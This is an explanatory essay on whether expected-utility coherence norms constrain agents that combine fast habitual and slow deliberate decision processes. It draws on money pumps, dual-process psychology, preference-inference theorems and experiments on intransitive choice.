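# Whether coherence norms constrain agents that mix fast and deliberate processes

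## Coherence norms and agents with more than one decision process

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it should choose. Much of it concerns coherence norms, which are requirements on how an agent's preferences, beliefs or choices fit together, whatever their content. A person can prefer tea to coffee, or coffee to tea, without breaking a coherence norm. But someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea breaks one, because no ranking of the three drinks matches those preferences.

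Theorists usually state coherence norms for an agent with one set of preferences and one set of beliefs, but many agents do not work that way. On the first morning of a new job, a driver may turn towards the old office out of habit, though a moment's thought would have led them to turn the other way. The habitual turn comes from a fast process, which responds at once from habit, a cue or a simple rule, without comparing consequences. Thinking about the route is a deliberate process, which uses time or computation to weigh options or evidence. An agent that acts on both kinds of process is a mixed-process agent, and its processes can produce different answers to the same question. It is then unclear what the norms apply to, and whether the agent loses anything, or does anything wrong, by violating them.

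### The axioms and the theorem

The most familiar coherence norms are the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in 1944. They concern preferences over lotteries, a lottery being any option that yields certain outcomes with certain probabilities. (A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.) Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as well as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not; indifference, A ~ B, means that both hold. Finally, pA + (1−p)B stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *there are no coherence theorems*, states the axioms in a form close to this:

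- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always decides the matter.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both options leaves their order alone.

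Each of these axioms can be questioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) challenges completeness by suggesting that a sensible agent might be unable to rank making two more people literate against having two more people reach the age of sixty. Continuity looks wrong to people who think they would accept no chance of death for $10, though most of them would take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 note.

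The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. In it, people choose between two options before one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. The first option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The second pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100, and nothing on ticket 1. Many people choose the sure $2,400. But when tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many switch to the option that can pay $2,500. Independence forbids this switch because both options changed in the same way. Theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake.

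What the axioms buy is a number for every option. The expected utility of a lottery L is

EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(Oₖ)

where the Oₖ are its possible outcomes, pₖ is the probability of each, and u(Oₖ) is the outcome's utility, a measure of how much the agent values it. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4.

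Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that works has the form a·u + b, with a positive. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the statistician Leonard Savage later proved a representation theorem that derives both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences.

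These results don't imply that an agent that can be described as maximising expected utility actually calculates it. Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* gives the example of a bank machine, which can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic but isn't one. The paper also imagines Sherlock Holmes acquiring Moriarty's beliefs and desires while keeping all his old preferences. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem applies to him exactly as before, even though he no longer maximises expected utility given his new beliefs and desires.

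*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, treats maximising expected utility as a condition on which acts an agent chooses, not on how it chooses them. Brushing one's teeth out of habit can satisfy this condition with little effort, while stopping to calculate the expected utility of brushing may well be worse than either brushing or not. An agent with two decision processes can therefore be coherent, but it becomes incoherent when the two rank the same options differently and the resulting choices fit no single utility function.

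### Money pumps and Dutch books

A representation theorem does not give anyone a reason to satisfy its axioms. Philosophers have mostly tried to supply that reason by pointing to what can happen to an agent that violates them.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it certainly worse off by its own preferences. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay £1 for the option it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and £1, then B for C and £1, then A for B and £1. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A again but £3 poorer, and its preferences don't prevent it from repeating the same trades.

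Preferences like these need not be silly one at a time. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic choosing among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Between neighbouring ranks the academic goes for prestige, because the difference in pay is small. Between the top rank and the bottom one, the difference in pay is large enough to win. A dean who charges $20 a swap can walk the academic round the three contracts indefinitely. (An agent that foresaw the three offers would stop after the first swap; Gustafsson has more elaborate pumps for that agent, and their premises are a matter of dispute.)

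The corresponding argument about belief concerns credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The laws of probability require that a logical truth get credence 1, and that when two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equal the sum of the credences in each. Credences in rain and in no rain must therefore add up to 1. For example, an agent might have credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. This agent will consider 70p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, because a 0.7 chance of £1 is worth 70p. By the same reasoning, it will pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it does not rain. If it buys both, it spends £1.20 and gets back exactly £1, so it loses 20p whether or not it rains. A set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.

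The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general result that whenever an agent's betting prices violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. If the two credences above had summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead of selling them. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no such set exists when the prices obey the laws, given some restrictions on the bets. Both results are about bets that somebody places and settles, so an agent with incoherent credences loses no money this way if it declines to bet or never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

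In each of these stories, the agent has a single list of prices. But a mixed-process agent may quote one price immediately and a different one after thinking.

### Fast answers, slow answers and what decides between them

Psychologists have worked with the division between fast and deliberate thinking since the 1960s, often under the names "system 1" and "system 2". De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, illustrates the usual account with two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red; the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. People often choose the large tray, where nine reds catch the eye, although it gives a 9 per cent chance of winning and the small tray gives 10. On the traditional dual-process account, the count of red marbles supplies an answer immediately, working out the ratio takes effort,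 and people tend to spare themselves the effort. (Fast answers are often right, too.)

Choosing the large tray is also a minor case of incoherence. The small tray offers a 10 per cent chance of the prize and the large tray a 9 per cent chance, with nothing otherwise. The trays therefore differ only in 1 per cent of the probability, which is a win with the small tray and a loss with the large one. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers the prize to nothing must prefer the small tray. A person who reaches for the large tray and a minute later explains why the small one is better has given two answers, and only the second fits the axiom.

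An agent's arbitration rule is whatever settles which process's answer it gives on a given occasion. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed such a rule for habit and planning. In their model, a habit is a stored number for each action that records how much reward the action has tended to lead to. The number is quick to look up but doesn't record what the reward was. Planning searches a tree of possible consequences step by step, which takes time and memory and grows less reliable with each step.

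The difference shows up when an experimenter makes the reward less desirable. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds them until they are full or pairs the food with illness. Moderately trained rats press much less after that. After long training on one lever and one food, they press about as much as before, because the stored number has not changed. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain follows whichever process is more certain of its estimate. Planning is more certain early on because it makes better use of limited experience. For an action several steps away from its reward, habit becomes more certain with practice, because looking up a number adds no errors of calculation. Their simulations reproduce the broad pattern in the rat data, which supports the rule but falls well short of showing that brains use it. Both processes in the model are standard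 methods in machine learning, so a programmer can build an artificial agent with the same two processes and the same rule for choosing between them.

People who know a new rule can still often act on the old one when they have little time to respond. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) had 28 volunteers practise for six days, giving one of two responses to each of four coloured buildings. They then reversed the correct response for two of the buildings, made sure the volunteers had learned the change, and controlled how long they had to prepare each answer. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the volunteers were right about 89 per cent of the time on the unchanged buildings and 64 per cent on the changed ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, they gave the old, now wrong responses about 28 percentage points less often.

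Arbitration depends on more than time, however. In a companion experiment, Rafei and colleagues told 29 other volunteers that one of the rewards had lost its value and that they should stop responding for it. Extra time did not reduce the number of responses for the worthless reward, and a drop appeared only after correcting for how readily people responded at all. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people 600 milliseconds per response. Even at that speed, people relied on a practised sequence when it agreed with their goal and held it back when it did not.

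Psychologists also dispute whether fast and deliberate thinking are two kinds of process. Speed, effort and attention all come in degrees, so "fast" and "deliberate" might name the ends of a continuum. De Neys has argued that the dispute can't be settled and isn't useful. The philosopher Dewey, replying to him, thinks it is worth pursuing if the question becomes whether thinking uses one broad type of algorithm or two. The answer matters little for coherence norms, because the difficulty arises whenever processes within one agent can produce conflicting results, whether they differ in kind or only in degree.

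### Three senses of "constrain"

The claim that coherence norms constrain an agent may be descriptive, meaning that the agent's preferences roughly satisfy the axioms and we can predict its choices accordingly. This claim is poorly supported for people. Meacham and Weisberg note that many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though both trips save $10. We can always find a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps by supposing that the shopper values savings as a percentage of the price. But if utility can include every impulse and habit, we learn almost nothing about people from the claim that they maximise it.

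A different claim is that losses push agents towards coherence. An agent that keeps losing £3 may learn to avoid the loss, go broke, or be rewritten by its designer. *there are no coherence theorems* makes a similar distinction between two uses of money-pump arguments. Philosophers generally use them to conclude that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, whereas writers on AI safety have used them to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. This prediction depends on the agent's circumstances, including whether anyone offers it the losing trades, how much it loses in each cycle, and whether the loss changes the process that caused it.

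Gustafsson argues that agents ought to be coherent. He needs only a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent, knowing what is coming, pays for something it could have kept for free. It does not matter whether anyone actually exploits the agent, because he objects to the structure of its preferences, not the size of its losses.

One of the three claims can be true when the others are false. A hermit with cyclic preferences who never trades is incoherent and feels no pressure to become coherent, but may still be irrational. If a bank drilled its dealers until their quotes never conflicted, the norms would then describe the dealers, but this would not settle whether they had been irrational before.

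The "ought" is the hardest of the three to apply to an agent that mixes fast and deliberate processes. Suppose that an agent, on reflection, prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but chooses C over A whenever it has to answer quickly. A trader who hurries it at the right moment can take £3 from it each time it trades A for C, C for B, and B for A. Yet neither the reflective ranking nor the quick habit, which concerns only A and C, contains a cycle. Anyone who says the agent has violated a norm still has to say which of its preferences, or which part of the agent, the norm applies to.

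## What the axioms apply to: choices, attitudes or the whole agent

The axioms constrain a relation, ≽, which can represent what an agent has chosen, an attitude such as liking one thing more than another, or how the whole system would choose if made an offer. These mostly give the same ranking in an agent with one decision process, so it seldom matters which one a theorist has in mind, but they can give different rankings in an agent with two.

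Suppose Ana's office canteen sells salad and chips at the same price. She picks the salad when she has time to think, but grabs the chips when people are waiting behind her.

### Observed choices

Economists have often treated preferences as whatever an agent's choices reveal. Each of Ana's processes accounts for some of her choices. An observer who knew which process was in control each day could group her lunches by process, and a ranking would fit each group. Without that grouping, she chooses salad over chips on some days and chips over salad on others, and no single ranking fits both. The observer can't explain this by calling her indifferent, because an indifferent diner would take the chips whenever they were 10p cheaper, and Ana still takes the salad when she has time to deliberate.

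The axioms aren't about records of this kind, as Richard Ngo argues in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), even though this one looks like a violation. They concern an agent's preferences at a single moment among mutually exclusive outcomes. Most of those preferences are hypothetical, since nobody can watch the agent choose a lottery, receive an outcome, and then go back and choose again. To apply the axioms to behaviour over time, we first have to decide what the outcomes are.

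Ngo compares defining outcomes as snapshots, meaning the state of the world at one instant, with defining them as trajectories, meaning the whole course of the world from beginning to end. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are snapshots, the traveller has paid $150 to end up where they could have stayed for free. If outcomes are trajectories, the traveller may have preferred the round trip to staying put.

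### The triviality objection

Once trajectories count as outcomes, no behaviour can violate the axioms. Rohin Shah, whose argument Ngo develops, raised this against the claim that sufficiently capable artificial agents will look coherent. The construction is easy. Give utility 1 to each act the agent performs, in the circumstances in which it performs it, and 0 to everything else. The agent then maximises utility by doing exactly what it does. In Ana's case:

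u(salad, unhurried) = u(chips, hurried) = 1

u(chips, unhurried) = u(salad, hurried) = 0

Even the victim of a money pump can be described as maximising expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that pays a penny a swap to go from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple. Its preferences don't form a cycle if we suppose that it values a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. Bales concludes that if all we know about an agent is that it acts as if maximising expected utility, we know nothing about what it will do.

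The usual reply is that the axioms gain content once we fix the outcomes in advance. If the only outcomes are salad and chips, whatever the length of the queue, Ana's choices conflict and no utility function over lunches fits them. Bales similarly restricts the utility functions we may attribute to an artificial agent to ones it could plausibly have, perhaps because they are simple or resemble those we find in existing systems. We must also restrict the agent's probabilities, or we could explain any choice by supposing strange beliefs, such as Ana believing that chips turn into salad on busy days. The axioms were attractive because they seemed to yield predictions from almost no assumptions, but with these restrictions we must know a good deal about the agent before we can use them.

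It is also easy to define outcomes badly. Ngo points out that snapshots exclude some ordinary aims. An author may want at least one person to read a book in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot can show whether this happened, because the records may be missing or forged. Taken strictly, the snapshots before and after the traveller's trip also differ, because the traveller arrives back in San Francisco older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the trip. They count as the same outcome only if someone decides to ignore these differences.

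Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions, but he still thinks the broad argument shows that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour. That seems too strong. We often ignore sunburn, usually for good reasons, and the axioms then rule out some behaviour. But those reasons come from what we know about the agent, not from the axioms.

Ana chooses the same lunches whether the queue changes how much she gets out of chips or only which process makes the choice. If chips comfort her when she feels harassed, then chips on a busy day are a different good from chips on a quiet one, and her choices are coherent. If the queue only changes which process makes the choice, it doesn't belong in the description of the outcome.

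### The polite guest

Amartya Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his example, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two.

The guest chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, where x is taking nothing, y is taking one apple and z is taking the other. This breaks a standard condition on consistent choice, that an agent who chooses an option from a set should also choose it from any subset that contains it. But the guest isn't confused, because it is rude to take the last apple but not to take one of two.

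Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, extend the formal theory to cover the guest's choices. They list each option that a norm forbids, along with the set in which it is forbidden. Here the list has one entry, which forbids y when the set is {x, y}. A preference relation then has to rank the chosen option at least as high as every permitted alternative, but not necessarily as high as the forbidden ones. Declining the last apple is therefore no evidence of how much the guest likes apples, and a ranking with y above x fits both choices.

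Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limits on what the list may contain, though they don't claim that every list is sensible. The theory can therefore become trivial again, because any behaviour will fit it if we list every option that the agent passed over as forbidden. As Sen said, we have to know something about the guest to tell good manners from an excuse made up afterwards.

It is harder to say what the axioms apply to when an agent has both fast and deliberate processes. Imagine a guest who leaves the last apple because she cares about manners. A second guest leaves it out of a childhood habit of never taking the last of anything. He stops himself before he has time to think, although he considers the rule silly and later regrets not taking the apple. The two guests make the same choices whether there is one apple or two, but only the second has a habit that conflicts with his considered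 view.

### Attitudes

The difference between the two guests suggests that the norms apply to the attitudes behind choices. Ana's deliberate preference for salad is clearly an attitude, because she can state it, give reasons for it, and change it if the kitchen changes the dressing. It is less clear whether an attitude lies behind the choice of chips.

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that a fast process can at least have intentions. They study artificial agents that learn by trial and error, with no model of what their actions will lead to. They borrow a definition from legal theory, on which an agent intends an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes that an act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. They also cite the philosopher Schlosser, who holds that habitual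 acts can be intentional.

The argument works better for people than for machines. Schlosser requires a conscious intention, either when the agent acts or earlier. A commuter who once decided to drive to the office meets this condition, but a program that has only ever received rewards presumably does not. The borrowed definition also raises a difficulty, because Daw and colleagues model a habit as a stored number with no record of the reward, and it is hard to find in that number the belief that pressing a lever brings food.

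The number does rank actions, so a process that always takes the action with the highest number satisfies completeness and transitivity within any one situation. But independence and continuity are about lotteries over outcomes, and a process that doesn't represent outcomes has no preferences over such lotteries. Katja Grace draws a similar boundary in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), where she says that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

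One part of an agent may therefore have the relevant attitudes even if the whole agent does not. If Ana's habit involves no attitude to chips, her choices at rushed lunches are slips, like typing errors, and violate no norm on preferences. If it does, she has two contrary attitudes. We might still count only the deliberate one as hers, but that would require a separate argument for giving deliberation authority.

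### Dispositions of the whole system

Bales avoids the question of attitudes by reading "the agent prefers A to B" as a claim about which of them it is disposed to choose if offered both. He claims only that this reading suits anyone who wants to predict behaviour, not that preferences really are dispositions. Unlike a record of past choices, it covers offers that nobody has made, and it doesn't depend on what a habit represents.

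A mixed-process agent's dispositions depend on the conditions. Which lunch Ana would choose, for example, depends on how long she has to decide. If we pick a standard length of time, we choose in advance which process's choice counts as hers. If we don't, Ana has no single disposition between salad and chips, although each of her processes would have one if it were always in control. Groups can be in the same position. Bales notes that a company board may have no consistent ranking of its options even when every member has one, because majority votes can favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

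### Why complete knowledge of behaviour is not enough

Knowing what Ana would do in every possible situation, hurried or not, would not settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe an agent by its policy π, which gives the action it takes in each situation. An explanation of the policy has two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An explanation fits the policy if p(R) = π.

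For any policy π and any reward function, some planner p produces π from that reward function, because p can be defined to produce π whatever reward function it receives. Ana's policy is therefore compatible with her wanting anything, given a suitably odd way of pursuing it.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The following explanations all come out close to the minimum:

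- The agent wants nothing (R is 0 everywhere), and the planner ignores R and produces π.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does (R is 1 for the action that π selects and 0 for any other), and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants the reverse of this, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations are short because they contain little beyond the information needed to produce π, which any explanation that fits must contain. The second is the triviality construction again. If we take any sensible explanation and reverse both what the agent wants and how it pursues its wants, we get an explanation of about the same length that produces the same behaviour from the opposite goals.

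These results assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. That is a reasonable assumption, though one can contrive languages where the results fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the silly ones. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of each bias, for example how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't favor the sensible explanation.

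With most agents we can shrug this off. Nobody seriously thinks that a chess champion is trying to lose and keeps failing. But consider what we might say about Ana:

| What Ana wants | How she pursues it | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, every day | Sensibly when she has time; by habit when hurried | The hurried lunches |
| Salad when unhurried, chips when hurried | Sensibly, every day | None |
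| Chips, every day | Sensibly when hurried; with time, she talks herself out of them | The unhurried lunches |

All of these predict the same lunches, and Ana's friends might believe any of them. Simplicity does little to help us choose, because the top and bottom rows are mirror images and about equally long. A canteen manager who wanted to give Ana what she wants would have reason to slow the queue if the top row is true, and to speed it up if the bottom row is true.

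Armstrong and Mindermann work through a case with the same structure, in which a switch marks whether a machine has manipulated a person. The person's behaviour is consistent with either of two readings: the person stays rational and has new wants whenever the switch is on, or the wants stay the same and the machine has overridden them.

They also consider requiring the wants and the planner to be about equally complex, which would exclude the silly explanations in the list above. They reply with a case in which a simple test divides the possible situations into two groups. In one group the agent acts regardless of what it wants, and in the other it wants to do whatever it does. As a psychological description, this is a mixed-process agent that uses the test as its arbitration rule. A requirement that excluded this agent because of its structure would probably also exclude the top row of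 Ana's table.

None of the rows gives Ana incoherent preferences. The framework allows an agent only one reward function, so a conflict between two processes must be represented either as wants that vary with the situation or as a flaw in the planner. An observer who thinks each process has its own wants cannot represent that separately.

### Preferences as patterns

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in an agent's behaviour and thinking. On this view, a preference for salad needn't belong to any particular process. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson go further and treat the preference as part of a pattern in what the agent does. For them, roughly, an agent prefers A to B if the interpretation that best predicts and explains its behaviour as a whole includes that preference.

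An interpretationist can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem but deny that the shortest explanation that fits is the best one. "Ana wants whatever she does" can't help us predict her next lunch, because we would have to know what she will eat to know what she wants. Good interpretations also assume that people mostly want intelligible things and pursue them fairly sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that some assumption of this kind is necessary. They observe that people constantly judge one another's goals and lapses and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

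An agent's internal workings are another source of evidence about what it wants and believes. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If we found that her decision procedure computes the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first have to know which of her internal states represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

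For a mixed-process agent, the surrounding behaviour often determines which interpretation is best. The driver who turns towards the old office out of habit will notice, turn round, and apologise for being late. A preference for reaching the new office explains nearly all of this, so the wrong turn counts as a lapse. If Ana leaves her desk early to beat the queue, that supports the top row of her table. If she praises salad but always arrives at the busiest moment, the bottom row becomes more plausible. If she grabs the chips in a hurry even when she knows they are burnt, that counts against the middle row, because nobody wants burnt chips. This method gives deliberation no special standing, and the best interpretation will sometimes fit the habit better than the deliberate judgement.

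Sometimes no interpretation of the whole agent will be best. Two sets of preferences, one for each process, may predict behavior far better than any single set. Like the divided board, Ana would then have no preferences of her own about lunch, although her parts would have definite ones.

The axioms rule nothing out if all we have is a record of choices and we may describe the outcomes as we please. They mostly don't apply to a fast process that doesn't represent outcomes, or to a whole agent that we can explain only with two separate interpretations. They apply in the ordinary way to the deliberate process, and to a whole agent with one best interpretation, whose lapses count as failures to act on its preferences. In the clash between salad and chips, Ana herself violates the axioms on only two of the readings. Either both processes have attitudes and both attitudes are hers, or ≽ stands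 for her dispositions and we have good reason to leave the queue out of our description of the outcomes.

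## How coherent processes combine into incoherent choices

Ana is inconsistent about a single pair of lunches. An agent can also be incoherent even if it answers each question the same way every time and each of its processes has a coherent ranking.

Suppose Omar is booking a room on a website that shows him two hotels at a time. Hotel A costs £120 a night, B costs £100 and C costs £80. His fast process ranks them by their photographs as A, B, C, from best to worst. His deliberate process uses everything he knows and ranks them C, A, B, because C is next to the station and B is above a nightclub. Omar deliberates only when the two prices differ by more than £30.

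- A or B: the prices are £20 apart, so he goes by the photographs and picks A.
- B or C: the prices are again £20 apart, so he goes by the photographs and picks B.
- A or C: the prices are £40 apart, so he stops to think and picks C.

He has chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function that fit these choices would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Yet each process has its own utility function. The values 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit the fast process, and 2, 1 and 3 fit the deliberate one.

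The cycle comes from Omar's arbitration rule. Both processes prefer A to B, so the result depends on which process handles each of the other two pairs, and only the arrangement he actually uses produces a cycle. If one process handled both pairs, his choices would follow that process's ranking. If he deliberated about B and C but went by the photographs for A and C, he would choose A over B, C over B, and A over C. Those choices form the coherent ranking A, C, B, even though neither process has that ranking.

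He could also avoid cycles by combining the two processes' utilities instead of choosing by one of them. If he added the utilities, A would score 5, C 4 and B 3. A weighted sum of two utility functions is itself a utility function, so an agent that always chooses by the same weighted sum can't cycle, however much its processes' rankings differ.

### Switching and randomness

People who face the same choice repeatedly often don't choose the same way each time, but with two processes, this variability alone doesn't explain cycles. Suppose Omar's arbitration rule were a biased coin that put the fast process in charge 60 per cent of the time, whichever pair he faced. He would then choose A over B every time, B over C 60 per cent of the time, and A over C 60 per cent of the time. His majority choices, meaning the option he picks more than half the time from each pair, would follow the ranking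 A, B, C.

This holds for any two strict rankings with unequal chances. Let R be the likelier ranking and q its chance, so that q is more than 1/2. Take any two options and call the one that R places higher x. The agent picks x whenever R is in control, and perhaps at other times too, so it picks x with a chance of at least q. Every majority choice therefore agrees with R, and R contains no cycle. (With a fair coin, the pairs on which the rankings disagree are tied and have no majority choice.)

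The proof fails for three rankings because it is possible that none of them has a chance above 1/2. Suppose an agent follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox for voters in 1785, and it applies equally to one person's moods. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May used experimental evidence and theory to argue that in many economic situations no utility function represents a person's preferences, even approximately.

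But a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that the person was ever incoherent. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times each. When the student starts to doubt her rationality, she explains that she picks whichever place is nearer to where she has been teaching, which is near the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. On any one day, she ranks the three places by distance, which can't produce a cycle.

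Her majorities are only two in three because the student offers every pair equally often on each day. If he had offered the choice between the alumni centre and the library only on Mondays, between the library and the coffee shop only on Wednesdays, and between the coffee shop and the alumni centre only on Fridays, she would have followed the cycle every time. Omar's £30 rule works in the same way, because it ties each pair of hotels to one process.

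### The triangle inequality

There is a way to tell the two timetables apart from the choices alone. Take any one ranking of A, B and C. Score 1 if A is above B, add 1 if B is above C, and subtract 1 if A is above C. The total is never more than 1, because a ranking that earns both points must also place A above C and so lose one. A fixed mixture, in which the chance of each ranking is the same for every pair, has a total that is an average of these scores. So it can't exceed 1 either:

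P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is the triangle inequality, and it holds for any three options and a fixed mixture of any number of rankings. The adviser on her ordinary timetable scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just passes. Omar scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which fails by the widest possible margin. The converse also holds if the agent must always pick one of the two options and there are at most five options in total. In that case, whenever the chances satisfy all the triangle inequalities, some fixed mixture of rankings produces exactly those chances.

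An adviser can pass this test even if his majority choices form a cycle, as the first adviser does, and can fail it even if they don't. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser, who picks the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the test's limit of 1, so he can't be choosing by distance on any timetable that treats the pairs alike. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which sets out the same test for language models, also notes that neither condition implies the other.

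Omar could still fail with a much looser arbitration rule. Suppose the fast process handles 90 per cent of his choices between B and C but only 60 per cent of those between A and C. Both processes prefer A to B, so the total is 1 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.3, and he fails. If we swap the two percentages, the total is 1 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.7 and he passes, even though his rule depends just as much on the pair. So a pass doesn't show that an agent is using a fixed mixture of rankings, although a failure rules out every such mixture.

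### Choices between gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles in the laboratory using five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, gamble b an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on to gamble e, which offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in this sequence and the better chance when they were far apart, much as Omar changes his method when the prices are far apart.

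Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. The first participant picked a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but picked a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight had majority choices that broke transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test confirmed the violation for five. One participant said afterwards that he had gone by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to cycles, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

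Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed these data using the triangle inequality. The first participant broke it. For gambles a, d and e, for example, the total is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But each proportion comes from only 20 choices, and a person with a fixed mixture of rankings could easily have deviated this much by chance (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin, even though Tversky had picked all eight because they seemed prone to cycle.

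They then ran the experiment again with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without selecting them in advance. One set of gambles was Tversky's, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. In the second set, all five gambles had the same expected value, $8.80, which was meant to make cycles more likely by making the trade-off between prize and chance harder. In the third set, the prizes were goods such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices, including practice and distractors, and knew that one of them would be played for real. Of the 54 sets of results, one for each student and set of gambles, two broke the triangle inequalities significantly, both from the same student. Tests at the 5 per cent level would produce two or three such results by chance even if nobody ever had a cyclic preference.

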